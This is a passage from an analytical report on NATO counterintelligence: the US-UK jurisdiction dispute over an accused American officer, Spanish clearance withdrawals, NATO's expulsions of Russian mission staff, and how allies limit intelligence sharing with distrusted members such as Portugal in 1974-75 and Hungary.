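American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Tyner had been talking to British authorities without realising it (Miller and Cook, 2026, *U.S. soldier accused of spying for Russia identified*). CBS News called the arrest a sting. If British officers were posing as Russians, that would explain why a US official could say that no information had reached Moscow, and it would fit the Kremlin's statement that it had nothing to do with the case. Tyner does not appear to have commented publicly, and his suspected motive is unknown.

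At first the two governments seem to have agreed that Britain would prosecute first. An Army official told Nieberg that Britain was to charge Tyner and finish its case, then send him home, where he could face a separate military case (*Army lieutenant colonel arrested in UK over allegedly spying for Russia*, 2026). But on Sunday 15 November, when British charges were expected within a day or so, American officials asked for custody, arguing that the NATO Status of Forces Agreement gave the United States the primary right to try him.

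### Who goes first under Article VII

NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement covers the legal status of one member's forces in another's territory. Under Article VII, if an act breaks the law of only the soldier's own state or only the host state, only that state may try him. If it breaks the law of both, as spying for Russia normally would, either may try him, and the article determines which has the primary right.

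The parent nation's military authorities have the first right to prosecute if the offence is "solely against the property or security of that State", or solely against another member of its force or that person's property. They also have it if the offence arises from something the soldier did or failed to do in performing official duty. In all other cases the host nation has the first right. Either state may give up its right, and it must give "sympathetic consideration" to a request to do so if the other state considers the case particularly important.

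Article VII gives an officer's own country priority to prosecute offences "solely" against its security, but that word is hard to apply in a NATO headquarters. Suppose an American officer at a headquarters in Britain offers Russia a list of American soldiers with gambling debts. The United States could say that the offence is solely against its own security. If he offers the corps's plan for defending Estonia, with the positions of British brigades, he has also endangered Britain, which should then have priority as the host. The United States could still claim priority because he had the plan through his job, but selling it would hardly count as performing his duty. Estonia and the other nations in the corps would have no priority under Article VII, however much they stood to lose.

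What Tyner allegedly offered or disclosed isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which government had the better claim to prosecute him. The grounds for his arrest suggest that Britain's claim was at least plausible. Section 1 of the National Security Act concerns information restricted to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, so the police apparently suspected an offence against Britain as well. Britain may therefore have waived a right to prosecute first, though neither government has said so.

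The dispute took about two days to resolve. British police had sent their case to the Crown Prosecution Service, which consulted the Attorney General's Office and the Americans. On 17 November the police announced that Tyner was in US military custody, as CNA's *UK hands NATO-assigned American soldier accused of Russia spying to US* (2026) confirms. Laurence Taylor, the head of Counter Terrorism Policing, said only that the decision followed "existing international protocols". Inquisitr's *U.S. military takes custody of officer suspected of spying for Russia* (2026) notes that it was not known where the Americans were holding him or whether he had left Britain. CBS News reported that he was likely to face charges soon.

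The United States also has to choose between military and civilian courts. A NATO official expected the Army to try Tyner under military law, but Nieberg notes that federal civilian judges usually handle such cases. They sentenced an Army intelligence analyst to a little over seven years for selling secret documents, and a sailor who spied for China to more than 16.

Article VII would also have allowed the original plan for two trials. It bars a second state from trying someone again for the same offence only within the same territory, so a British verdict would not have prevented an American trial in the United States.

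A parent nation can avoid the question by waiting until the suspect comes home. France arrested its lieutenant-colonel posted to Naples while he was on holiday in France, and Germany arrested Rainer Rupp, the East German spy at NATO, during a visit home. But the suspect may keep reading secrets in the meantime.

Article VII matters much less for someone like Claire Z because it gives the parent nation rights over people subject to its military law, and a civilian intern probably isn't. A member of a national delegation in Brussels would be harder to prosecute than either of them. Delegates have diplomatic immunity under the Ottawa agreement, so Belgium could not try one unless the delegate's government waived it. Governments must waive immunity when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the purpose of the immunity, but each government judges this for itself.

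### Losing a clearance without a trial

A state can withdraw a clearance without proving espionage. A Spanish naval officer served at Allied Maritime Command, which monitors Russian ships and submarines from Northwood, near London. In October 2024, after separating from his wife, he began a relationship with a woman he had met on Tinder, a British and Polish citizen born in the Soviet Union. That December he brought her to a Christmas event at the base on an escorted visitor's pass, and she reportedly behaved suspiciously there.

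NATO opened a security investigation in the first half of 2025, and Spain opened its own. The officer lost his Spanish clearance, returned to Spain that year and was no longer welcome at Northwood. When the couple later tried to re-enter the base, guards turned them away and the police came but arrested no one. Libertad Digital's *La OTAN apartó a un comandante español por un romance* (2026) summarises these details from reports by the London broadcaster LBC and The Telegraph, which cited court documents.

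The woman denies being a Russian agent and says the officer never discussed his work with her. No investigation is reported to have found evidence against her. *Alerta por espionaje en la OTAN* (Muñoz and Castro, 2026) cites Spanish defence and navy sources who said nothing could be proved, but its headline still calls her a Russian spy.

Spain has not published its reasons, but it could have had some even if she was innocent. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, an officer of Russia's FSB invited her for coffee while she was visiting her sick father in St Petersburg. He spent about two hours asking her about the NATO investigation and her relationship with the Spaniard. If she had been working for the FSB, it would presumably have known most of the answers already. But the meeting suggests that Russian intelligence knew about the couple and could put pressure on her through her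 father. Under NATO's criteria, that kind of vulnerability can count against an officer even if his partner has done nothing wrong.

The facts were firmer in the second case. In July 2026 Spain's National Court upheld the decision of the CNI, the Spanish intelligence service, to withdraw a navy sergeant's clearance. The details come from BlackSeaNews' *В Іспанії закрили доступ до секретних даних військовому*, a Ukrainian summary of El País reporting. The sergeant served on a submarine and had been cleared for NATO SECRET for about a year and nine months. He married a Russian citizen in Turkey in December 2023 but did not register the marriage in Spain until April 2025. He had been a Ukrainian citizen before becoming Spanish, and had also concealed that he acquired Russian citizenship after Russia annexed Crimea.

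Spanish rules require people with a clearance to report important personal changes, including marriage, and allow Spain's intelligence service, the CNI, to withdraw the clearance if they don't. The CNI also objected to the serviceman's profiles on Facebook, the Russian network VK and other sites, where he openly said he was in the Spanish armed forces. He explained that he used them to meet women, mainly Slavic ones. In a security interview he said that if Spain ever fought Russia, he would ask not to take part. The court found "doubts" about his loyalty to Spain.

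The hidden marriage and citizenship are the strongest of these reasons, because officials can verify them and he had a duty to report the marriage. His answer about a war is relevant for a submariner, but it was candid. If people lose their clearances for such answers, others will learn to lie in interviews.

These decisions could be lawful even if neither Spaniard was a spy. A criminal court decides whether someone committed an offence, while a security authority decides whether it can still rule out a serious risk. Reasonable doubt about loyalty therefore counts against the holder of a clearance. Requiring much stronger proof has its own dangers. In 1995, Estonia could not reject Herman Simm without evidence fit for a court.

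The low standard makes a right of appeal more important, and NATO leaves that to each state. The sergeant's lawyer called the ruling "illogical" and said he would appeal to Spain's Supreme Court. Judges can establish whether a man hid his marriage, but it is harder for them to overrule an intelligence service on how dangerous that makes him, particularly if part of the evidence is secret. The woman from Northwood has even less recourse, because she had no clearance and so has no decision to appeal.

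### Where a case can stall

A case that ends in a trial usually passes through five steps, although the order can change.

| Step | Who acts | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Colleagues, security staff or a friendly service | Odd behaviour has innocent explanations |
| Report | The headquarters, to the host and parent nations | The parent nation may doubt the report or want to handle it alone |
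| Suspend | The parent nation for the clearance, the headquarters for access | Suspension warns the suspect |
| Arrest | Police in the host or parent nation | The suspect has immunity or has left the country |
| Choose a court | The host and parent nations | Both claim the case, or neither wants to reveal secrets in court |

The hardest decision about sequence is whether to suspend a suspect before arresting them. About three months passed between the alarm at SHAPE and the search of Claire Z.'s workplace, and it is not public whether SHAPE restricted her access in the meantime. Cutting off her access in April would have protected more documents, but it might also have prompted her, if she was a spy, to destroy evidence or leave. Italian investigators faced the same choice with Walter Biot and let him continue until they could catch him with his Russian contact.

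The parent nation can also halt a case by rejecting the accusation. If Belgium suspected a Hungarian officer at SHAPE but Hungary disagreed, he would keep his clearance and his post. Belgium could still arrest him for breaking Belgian law, but it would need evidence it could use in court, some of which might belong to other allies. A 1952 protocol also makes the official documents of NATO's military headquarters inviolable unless the headquarters waives this protection, so Belgian police would need a waiver to seize the files they thought he had copied.

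## What did expelling Russian officers from NATO headquarters achieve?

A Russian spy with diplomatic immunity is even harder to prosecute than an allied delegate, because Moscow would have to waive the immunity. Governments that catch one usually send him home instead. NATO has no territory, so it cannot order anyone out of Belgium. It can, however, withdraw a person's accreditation, which means it no longer recognizes him as a member of a mission to the alliance. NATO did this to 17 Russians between 2009 and 2021, after which Russia suspended its mission.

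### Why Russia had a mission at NATO

Russia was a partner of the alliance and signed a cooperation agreement with it, the Founding Act, in 1997. NATO's *Relations with Russia* explains that Russia opened its mission to NATO in 1998 to make regular contact easier. NATO opened an information office in Moscow in 2001 and a military liaison mission there in 2002. That year the two sides also set up the NATO-Russia Council, where Russia met the member states as an equal. They worked together on submarine rescue, supply routes to Afghanistan and training Afghan helicopter mechanics.

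NATO has described the Russian staff's access to its headquarters before April 2014 as "extensive", without giving details. That access put them among people who could read the allies' secret papers, though it did not entitle them to do so.

Suppose Eva worked in Brussels in 2012, and a Russian intelligence officer was posing as a second secretary at Russia's mission to NATO. He could introduce himself at a reception, ask about supply routes and invite her to lunch, and neither of them would need an excuse. After a few lunches he might learn about her €40,000 debt and offer to pay for a harmless summary of NATO's logistics. He would lose his post if she reported him, but he would not go to prison. If she accepted, he could write his reports in the mission's offices, which Belgian police could not search.

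A case from Budapest shows the same approach. In May 2026, Hungary quietly expelled Artur Sushkov, a third secretary at the Russian embassy. The investigative outlet VSquare identified him as an intelligence officer. According to EUalive's *Hungary expels 10 Russian diplomats as Budapest toughens line on Moscow*, he attracted attention by seeking private meetings with people at two institutes close to the government of the time. The cover works because asking a foreign policy researcher to coffee is an ordinary part of a diplomat's job.

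The cover also has a weakness. The host government has a list of every accredited diplomat, so its counterintelligence officers know whom to watch.

### The sequence from 2009 to 2021

| Date | NATO's step | Limit on the mission | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Withdrew two accreditations | None reported | Retaliation for the Simm case |
| April 2014 | Ended free access for all but four staff | None reported | Russia's actions in Ukraine |
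| April 2015 | Limited the size of all partner missions | 30 | Officially, a practical measure |
| March 2018 | Withdrew seven accreditations and refused three | 20 | The Salisbury poisoning and Russia's wider conduct |
| October 2021 | Withdrew eight accreditations | 10 | The eight were intelligence officers |

The 2014 restrictions probably did the most to protect the building. From 8 April that year, only the ambassador, his deputy and two support staff could enter freely. Anyone else from the mission had to be announced, registered and escorted, like an ordinary visitor. NATO pointed out that this was still more access than any Russian ministry had given NATO's staff in Moscow.

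The Russian mission nevertheless kept about 50 people. In April 2015 NATO limited the missions of all 41 partner countries to 30 staff each. A spokeswoman said the limit was not aimed at Russia, but Russia was thought to be the only country above it, according to Associated Press' *NATO downsizing Russian delegation*. NATO also said it needed to fit a growing number of partners into its new headquarters. A Russian foreign ministry official called these reasons far-fetched and said NATO was in effect ousting Russian diplomats, according to Interfax's *Cuts of NATO partner-countries' missions de facto targets Russia* (2015).

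He was probably right that security was one of the motives. Atlantic Council's *NATO Reduces Size of Russian Delegation After Internal Reports of Espionage* cites Western officials who said the limit followed a confidential assessment by NATO's Civilian Intelligence Committee, which represents the members' intelligence services. The committee had concluded that some of the delegation were using their status to spy. The officials expected a smaller mission to make the spying easier to manage, but not to end it.

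Limiting the number of staff was a flawed defence against spies because Russia could choose whom to keep. It had nine months to comply and could have sent home 20 genuine diplomats while keeping every intelligence officer.

In 2018 NATO itself chose which Russian officials to remove. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury on a former Russian double agent and his daughter, more than 25 countries expelled over 150 Russian diplomats, according to NATO (2018). On 27 March Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg withdrew the accreditation of seven members of Russia's mission to NATO and refused three pending accreditation requests. NATO also lowered the limit on the mission's size by ten, so Russia could not fill the vacant posts.

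Stoltenberg told reporters that Russia would now have "a reduced capability to do intelligence work". One reporter objected that NATO had already cut the mission's access after Crimea and that Russia's behaviour had not improved. According to NATO's transcript, Stoltenberg replied that Russia was facing consequences through the allies' unity, sanctions and higher defence spending. That may have been true, but it concerned deterrence and did not show that Russian officers in Brussels had lost any sources.

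Three and a half years later, in October 2021, NATO expelled eight more Russians, whom a spokesperson called "undeclared Russian intelligence officers", according to CBS News' *NATO expels eight Russians it says were spies*. Governments sometimes tell each other which of their diplomats are intelligence officers, so that their services can work together. An undeclared officer pretends to be an ordinary diplomat. Stoltenberg said the decision was based on intelligence and was not linked to any particular event, as AFP's *NATO Says Had to React to Russian 'Malign Activities'* (2021) reports. NATO published no evidence against the eight.

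The mission could have no more than 20 members, so the eight NATO believed were spies made up at least two in five of its staff. Either NATO had missed them in 2018, or Russia had sent them later and NATO had accredited them. Either way, the 2018 cuts had not stopped Russia from using the mission for intelligence work.

### Russia closes the channel

On 18 October 2021 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, suspended his country's mission to NATO, including its chief military envoy. He said NATO had left practically no conditions for basic diplomatic work, according to DW's *Russia suspends mission to NATO* (2021). Russia also made NATO close its information office in Moscow and suspend its military liaison mission. It told the alliance to contact the Russian ambassador to Belgium instead.

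NATO had left Russia's mission ten places, any of which could have gone to an intelligence officer. Russia gave up all ten when it suspended the mission. But its embassy in Belgium stayed open, and an intelligence officer posted there would have the same immunity and could meet the same people socially.

Former NATO officials disagreed about how much contact the two sides had lost. In DW's *NATO-Russia diplomacy at a new low* (2021), Jamie Shea called the suspension "more symbolic than real", because the embassy, the allies' military attachés in Moscow and the hotline between senior commanders all remained. William Alberque was more worried, because the three NATO officers who had to leave Moscow had routinely phoned their Russian counterparts. He thought it valuable to know someone at the other end of the line, even if the calls never made news.

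Events partly support Shea. The NATO-Russia Council met in Brussels on 12 January 2022, less than three months after the suspension, so governments could still arrange high-level talks when they wanted them. The hotline is weaker support, since by NATO's account the two commanders had last spoken in April 2020. Alberque's concern is harder to test, because when a call prevents a misunderstanding, nothing visible happens.

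Contact between NATO and Russia shrank mostly for reasons other than the expulsions. NATO ended practical cooperation in 2014 over Crimea, and the NATO-Russia Council has not met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

There is no sign that the mission has reopened. In December 2025 Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, cited a statement by NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte about the Council and said that both the Council and the Founding Act had ceased to exist (Beyond the Horizon, *The Rise and Fall of the NATO-Russia Council*). The Founding Act's status is less clear. The historian Lozo (2026), in *Russia's history myths unmasked*, thinks it might officially still be in effect.

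Russian officials have given different accounts of the emergency channels that remain between NATO and Russia. In September 2026 one foreign ministry official told the newspaper Izvestia that NATO does not use them. In October Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko, a former ambassador to NATO, told the state news agency RIA Novosti that an emergency channel exists and is used when necessary. Both could be right if only Russia had been using the channel, or if NATO had started using it between the two statements.

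### Expulsions by individual allies

NATO's 17 withdrawals are few compared with the number of Russian diplomats European governments expelled after the invasion. The news outlet Vot Tak counted nearly 700 expelled between February 2022 and October 2025, according to The Insider's *Hungary expels Russian diplomats for the first time since 2018* (2026). The count covers the European Union, Britain, Norway, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

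Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, gave a higher total of more than 750 in October 2024, even though Vot Tak's count runs a year later. McCallum and Vot Tak presumably define an expulsion differently. McCallum said the great majority of those expelled were spies. In November 2022, when the total was about 600, he said more than 400 were spies. These are MI5's judgements, and no court has tested them.

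Hungary was the only EU member that did not take part. This left a gap, because an officer accredited in Budapest could drive to Vienna or Bratislava without passing a routine border check. After Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election, the new government told ten members of the Russian mission on 8 September to leave. The foreign minister accused them of activities unacceptable for diplomats but did not say what they had done (Mcgrath and Szandelszky, 2026, *Hungary expels 10 Russian diplomats as it shifts away from previous pro-Moscow*). Russia promised "an appropriate response".

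Russian retaliation is one drawback of such measures. In 2026, Germany closed a Russian consulate and cultural centre over an attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport, which it blamed on Moscow. Russia responded by closing the German consulate in St Petersburg and the Goethe-Institut centres in Russia. Western intelligence services presumably use diplomatic cover too, so each round of expulsions would also remove some of their own officers from Moscow.

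### Did the spying stop or move?

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, called the expulsions of 2022 the most significant strategic blow to Russia's intelligence services in recent European history. MI5 helped bring them about, so it had an interest in their success, but the claim is plausible. An officer who has spent three years getting to know officials in Brussels can't easily pass those relationships to a replacement. A nervous source may refuse to meet the new officer, or use the change as a chance to stop spying.

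Critics reply that Russia has turned to travelling officers, agents with false identities and online recruits. On the day of the Hungarian expulsions, Romania said it had detained a Russian citizen suspected of photographing NATO equipment and Ukrainian cargo aircraft. Romanian intelligence said he had taken instructions from an intermediary, an arrangement that would not have required an embassy officer.

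Some of these methods are much older than the expulsions, so their use since 2022 does not prove that Russia adopted them as a replacement. Sergei Yakovlev was already handling Herman Simm under a false Portuguese identity in 2001. Recruiting people online is newer, but few of those recruits have access to secrets, so they replace very little of what a diplomat could learn from an informal conversation with a NATO official.

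Simm's case is a better test of whether removing a handler ends an operation. Estonia deported his first handler, Valeri Zentsov, in 1999, but Zentsov kept running him for two more years. Simm could travel freely and was willing to continue, and he was valuable enough for Russia to make the effort. Russia might have lost an agent who had less access or had trouble explaining trips abroad.

Expulsions can also disrupt a spying operation that continues from elsewhere. Suppose Russian officers at an embassy meet 20 agents once a month, or 240 times a year. After the officers are expelled, six agents drop out, and travelling officers meet the other 14 every three months. Russia has kept 70% of its agents but holds only 56 meetings a year, less than a quarter as many as before. A critic and a security service could disagree about whether most of the spying had moved or been disrupted, because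 the critic counted agents and the service counted meetings.

Expulsion can even make an operation harder to detect. Counterintelligence officers who have identified a Russian diplomat as a spy can follow him to his sources. If he leaves, they may have to start again with a replacement they haven't identified. Expelling him therefore makes most sense once they have learned what they can from watching him, or when he is doing too much harm to wait.

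To tell disruption from displacement, researchers would need to know what happened to particular agents and to the information they supplied:

| Evidence | If expulsions disrupted the spying | If they mainly moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents recruited before an expulsion | Many lost contact for good | Most soon had a new handler |
| Secrets that reached Moscow | Fewer, later or less valuable | Much the same as before |
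| New recruits with clearances | Fewer | As many, recruited abroad or online |
| Russian officers in countries that expelled few | No increase | A clear increase |

Most of this evidence is in Russian files, and a defector could provide some of it. Trials can help with the first and third rows, because they often establish when an agent was recruited and how he met his handlers. The number of arrests is a poor guide by itself, because governments have been looking harder for spies since the invasion.

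Evidence from Hungary could help with the last row, because Hungary expelled no Russians in the first four years of the war, while its neighbours expelled some. If most of the ten Russians arrived in Budapest after the expulsions of 2022, Moscow may have moved work there from other capitals. The Hungarian government has not published their names or dates of arrival. Sushkov lived in Hungary from 2019 to 2022 and returned in February 2023, which is consistent with Moscow having moved work there or not.

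## How do allies keep secrets from a member they distrust?

Expelling Russian diplomats does little good if an ally's own government is passing information to Moscow. Vetting doesn't solve this either, because it only assesses individuals. A Hungarian colonel at NATO might pass every check and never speak to a Russian, but his job includes telling Budapest about the intelligence reports he reads in Brussels. His ministers, who may not need a clearance under national law, can then repeat that intelligence to anyone.

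NATO has no procedure for suspending a member, whereas the European Union can suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7 of its treaty. NATO allies who suspect a member government therefore have to decide case by case which papers it sees and which meetings it attends.

### Ways to leave an ally out

Suppose Norway hears from a source in Murmansk that Russian submarines are mapping undersea cables. The Norwegians want to warn the alliance, but they think one member would pass their report to Moscow, where investigators could identify the source.

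Originator control helps only if Norway attaches a restriction before the report enters the NATO system. Without that restriction, Norway has to keep the report as a national secret and give it directly to chosen allies.

It could also turn to an existing smaller group. The best known is Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Only three of the five belong to NATO, so 29 allies, including Norway, are outside the partnership. Five Eyes grew out of cooperation in the Second World War and was not meant to shut out a suspect ally, but its members can use it without explaining why a particular country is left out.

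Special categories such as ATOMAL fit only certain subjects. Norway couldn't use a nuclear label to protect a report about cables.

The simplest method is to write two versions. All 32 members read that Russian submarines are interested in cables, while a few allies get a fuller version that explains which cables and how Norway knows. A few ambassadors can discuss the fuller version over dinner before the formal meeting. Large allies were already filtering what they gave NATO when Herman Simm was spying in Estonia.

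| Method | Would the excluded government notice? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction by the originator | Only if it hears that the paper exists | Comes too late after an open release |
| Standing group, such as Five Eyes | It knows the group exists but not what members share | Leaves out trusted allies too |
| Special category, such as ATOMAL | Yes, because the rules are known | Covers only certain subjects |
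| Thinner paper for all members | Usually not | Trusted allies may get less as well |
| Informal meeting | Perhaps, through gossip | Cannot take decisions for the alliance |

### Portugal, 1974 and 1975

In April 1974 army officers overthrew the dictatorship in Portugal, a founding member of NATO. The Portuguese Communist Party, which was close to Moscow, joined the provisional government that followed.

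The State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976* summarises declassified documents that record the American alarm. In July Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, discussed with his staff whether Portugal's president, General António de Spínola, understood that Washington would dislike a communist government. Spínola resigned on 30 September. Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that communists and left-wing socialists now seemed to be in control, and called the situation "very grave".

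The United States then began to isolate Portugal inside NATO, starting with the Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers discuss the alliance's nuclear policy. According to *Um envolvimento de "baixa intensidade"*, a Portuguese account of American policy in those months, isolation was one of several kinds of pressure, which also included fact-finding missions, economic measures and a new team at the embassy in Lisbon. Portugal's representatives stopped attending NATO's nuclear meetings, and Spínola's successor, Francisco da Costa Gomes, accepted the exclusion.

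The Americans seem to have acted on the communists' ties to Moscow rather than on evidence of a leak. Those ties were enough to justify a measure this narrow, since Portugal kept its seat in the rest of the alliance. Nuclear plans would have been among the most damaging papers to lose, and the other allies could plan without Portugal because it had no nuclear weapons of its own.

Kissinger doubted that limited measures would be enough. In October he told Ford that Portugal was "probably down the drain". Later that month he warned Costa Gomes about the rise of the communists and offered American support if elections produced a non-communist government. Meanwhile, because they distrusted their ally's government, US officials were planning covert action to interfere in Portuguese politics.

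The crisis deepened after a failed right-wing coup on 11 March 1975. Ford told the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that he too considered Portugal a "top priority" for NATO action. On 27 March Kissinger asked Ford what they should do if "this kind of government" wanted to stay in NATO, and worried about the effect on Italy and France. He thought the United States would probably have to attack Portugal, presumably politically, and "drive them from NATO".

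NATO's treaty had no provision for expelling Portugal, and the United States also needed the Lajes air base in the Azores, a group of Portuguese islands in the Atlantic. The Americans had used the base in October 1973 to send military supplies to Israel, and the two governments were still negotiating a new agreement on it when the Portuguese dictatorship fell. If Portugal had been forced out of the alliance, the United States could have lost the base.

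The danger eventually passed because of changes in Portuguese politics. In January 1975 Kissinger had called the Socialist leader, Mário Soares, "massively incompetent", but in April Soares's party won about three times as many votes as the communists. That November moderate officers defeated a left-wing military revolt. Allies could undo Portugal's exclusion from nuclear planning once they trusted its government again. Expulsion, which Kissinger was considering only a month before the election, would have been much harder to reverse.

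### Hungary at NATO

Allies excluded Hungary less openly. Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, kept close ties with Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By June 2024 other members were giving Hungary less intelligence, directly and through NATO's central channels, according to a NATO official quoted by Panyi (2024) in *Goulash*, a newsletter from the investigative outlet VSquare. They shared the more sensitive material in groups without Hungary, and Hungarian officials usually didn't know these groups existed.

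A former deputy head of another EU country's intelligence service told Panyi that the problem was Hungary's political leadership. Allies might trust the country's senior intelligence officers, but anything they told those officers could reach Orbán in a report. Allies had also restricted what they shared with Slovakia after Robert Fico returned as prime minister in 2023.

Two politicians have described attempts to keep Hungarians out of meetings. Gabrielius Landsbergis was Lithuania's foreign minister when it hosted the 2023 NATO summit in Vilnius. Erling (2026) reports in *Lithuania warned in 2019 that Hungary posed NATO and EU leak risk* that, according to Landsbergis, the Lithuanians tried to keep Hungarian representatives out of sensitive discussions during the preparations. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that as early as 2019 Lithuania had asked for the Hungarian delegation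 to be excluded from a NATO meeting. But Vytautas Leškevičius, Lithuania's ambassador to NATO at the time, did not remember any such request.

The evidence that allies limited what they told Hungary is therefore fairly good, even though much of it comes from anonymous sources, but there is much weaker evidence that Hungary leaked NATO secrets. Landsbergis said another member had raised this suspicion in 2024, but he described it as "guesses". Tusk, a political opponent of Orbán, also spoke of suspicions. NATO declined to comment.

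Allies can stop sharing secrets with a member without proof, just as a state can withdraw an officer's clearance without proof of espionage. But the officer learns of the decision and may be able to appeal, whereas the Hungarian government could hardly answer a suspicion when it didn't know which meetings it had missed.

NATO reached a more open compromise with Hungary over Ukraine. Before the July 2024 summit, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg agreed that Hungary would contribute no people or money to NATO's new mission for coordinating aid to Ukraine. In return, Hungary would not block the other 31 members from going ahead. A country that takes no part in a mission has less need to know its details, so the arrangement may have given NATO a respectable reason to send Hungary fewer documents.

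### Hungary in the European Union

The accusations that became public in March 2026 were mainly about EU meetings. The Washington Post reported that Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, had for years phoned his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, during breaks. He allegedly told Lavrov what the ministers had discussed and suggested how Russia might respond. An unnamed security source told the newspaper that for years Moscow had in effect been "behind the table" at every EU meeting (Wakulska, 2026, *Hungarian minister shared EU confidential information with Russia for years, report claims*).

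Szijjártó called the report "fake news" intended to help the opposition win the election on 12 April. Days later he acknowledged consulting ministers from Russia, the United States, Turkey and Israel before or after EU meetings, which he called "perfectly natural". Orbán ordered an investigation into what he called the wiretapping of his minister (Hallam, 2026, *EU reacts to 'concerning' report of Hungarian leak to Russia*).

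The European Commission asked Budapest for an explanation, but Hungary kept its seat. Diplomats explained in the Kyiv Independent's *Suspected leaks to Moscow rattle EU* that governments can take decisions only in formal meetings, which always include all 27 members. Several diplomats deliberately said less in these meetings, and Tusk wrote that he spoke "only when strictly necessary". Governments also coordinated in smaller groups, although two diplomats insisted that these were meant to align countries with shared interests, not to bypass anyone.

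In April a group of news outlets published recordings of calls between Szijjártó and Lavrov from 2023 to 2025. *Kremlin Hotline* (Cieśla, Gielewska and colleagues, 2026) describes a call from 14 December 2023, when EU leaders were deciding whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Szijjártó left the room during a break and told Lavrov how the negotiations were going and what Hungary planned to do. In August 2025, after the American and Russian presidents met in Alaska, he told Lavrov that EU ambassadors had received a briefing on the summit and did not seem very happy.

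In another call, Szijjártó promised to send Lavrov an EU document through the Hungarian embassy in Moscow. A senior EU official was almost certain that the document was already public, which makes the call weaker evidence. A Western intelligence official suggested that Lavrov was testing how far Szijjártó would go, while an EU diplomat thought Szijjártó was merely a "useful idiot".

Szijjártó did not deny the calls but defended them as "sovereign diplomacy" that Hungary needed for its energy supply, and he blamed the leak on foreign secret services. A foreign minister is free to tell Moscow his own country's position, but sharing what other ministers think is harder to defend, because they understood the discussion to be confidential. Even if Szijjártó never passed on a classified paper, he could have helped Russia learn which governments were wavering over sanctions.

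His complaint about the recordings deserves more sympathy, because someone had apparently listened to a foreign minister's phone calls. It is unclear who did. If an allied service did, distrust of Hungary had gone well beyond leaving it out of meetings.

*"Sinister" and "Unacceptable"* (Cieśla, Gielewska and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the recordings appeared, Commission sources described an informal "diplomatic quarantine" in Brussels. Czech President Petr Pavel urged his country to reconsider what it shared with Budapest. Fico defended the calls, saying "Let everyone call whoever they want."

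### When the distrusted ally is the strongest

Allies have more to lose when they distrust the United States, which supplies much of the intelligence they rely on. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they sometimes no longer shared information with their American partners. They decided case by case, watching for political misuse of intelligence and for human rights violations. They also said working relations with the American agencies remained good.

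The Dutch worried about what the United States might do with their information, whereas Hungary's allies feared that their information would reach Russia. Suppose the Dutch had the phone number of a suspected smuggler. They might trust the Americans to keep it secret but fear that they would use it to find and kill him. Marking the report as secret would not prevent that. The Dutch could ask the Americans to promise how they would use the number, but if they doubted the promise, they would have to withhold it.

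Allies couldn't withhold intelligence from the United States very often. A small service that withholds too much risks getting less in return, and it may need American satellite pictures more than the Americans need its reports. In March 2025 Washington briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, which showed how quickly it can cut off a partner. Allies would also find it hard to leave the United States out of smaller groups, because so many of those groups depend on it.

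### What exclusion costs

The NATO official who spoke to Panyi said that withholding intelligence from Hungary affected everyone, because members shared less in the channels that all of them could read. In the submarine example, a Portuguese commander planning patrols might need Norway's full report. If Norway gives NATO only the thin version because it distrusts another ally, and leaves Portugal out of the smaller group that gets the full report, the commander won't see the details either.

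The earlier calculation's invented figures, 20 readers in each member state and one spy among every 10,000 cleared people, give a rough idea of the trade-off. If Norway excludes only the distrusted state, 620 people read the report, and the chance that at least one is a spy is about 6%. If Norway shares it with only seven careful states, 140 people read it, and the chance falls to about 1.4%. But 480 people in states Norway has no reason to distrust then go without the report, and some of them may need it.

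A small group also has fewer people who could notice an error. If the source in Murmansk had mistaken a survey ship for a submarine, a Danish analyst who had watched the same ship might have corrected the report, but only if someone had shown it to her.

Decisions can also take longer, because the allies in the small group first have to agree among themselves and then persuade the full Council without revealing all their reasons. The excluded government may notice that the others arrive with a finished text. It can still veto the plan, and even a loyal government might hesitate to approve a military operation without seeing the evidence.

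Exclusion can also hurt people in the distrusted country whom allies still trust. Panyi reported in 2024 that most department and section heads in Hungary's military intelligence service were considering resigning over what they saw as politicised leadership. If allies told them less, they would have had less to offer their own government and perhaps another reason to leave.

### How trust comes back

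Péter Magyar's party defeated Orbán in April 2026, and the ministers whom allies had distrusted left office. Changing the intelligence services takes longer. In June the new government asked Péter Buda, a former counterintelligence officer and critic of Orbán, to oversee strategy for all of them. Buda told Panyi (2026) in *Goulash* that he wanted to remove politics from the services, renew them professionally and adapt them to changed international conditions. His office would not run operations.

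In July the Hungarian authorities began investigating whether Szijjártó had informed Moscow about EU talks (HNonline.sk, *Szijjártóa vyšetrujú pre podozrenie zo spolupráce s Ruskom*, 2026). He gave up his seat in parliament and was leaving to join the Chinese carmaker BYD. In August the new defence minister, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, declared that "Hungary is back", which *Hungary's New Government is 'All in on NATO'* (West, 2026) calls a running motto. In September the government expelled ten members of the Russian mission.

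These steps make it much less likely that a minister is briefing Moscow. Allies do not appear to have announced whether they have resumed full intelligence sharing, and they have reasons to resume it gradually. Orbán's defence minister dismissed hundreds of senior officers in 2023, including at least 50 from military intelligence, so Magyar inherited services that a distrusted government had reshaped. Many of the remaining officers may be loyal, but allies would need time to find out. In September a group of Hungarian foreign policy experts and diplomats wrote in Népszava's *Taking Stock* (2026) that the country had returned to the West but that its foreign policy needed further changes.

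Allies could test the new arrangements by first sharing reports they could tolerate having leaked. A leak might show up in Russian behaviour, for example if a submarine suddenly changed its route. But seeing no change would prove little, because Russian commanders might ignore a useful report to protect the person who sent it.

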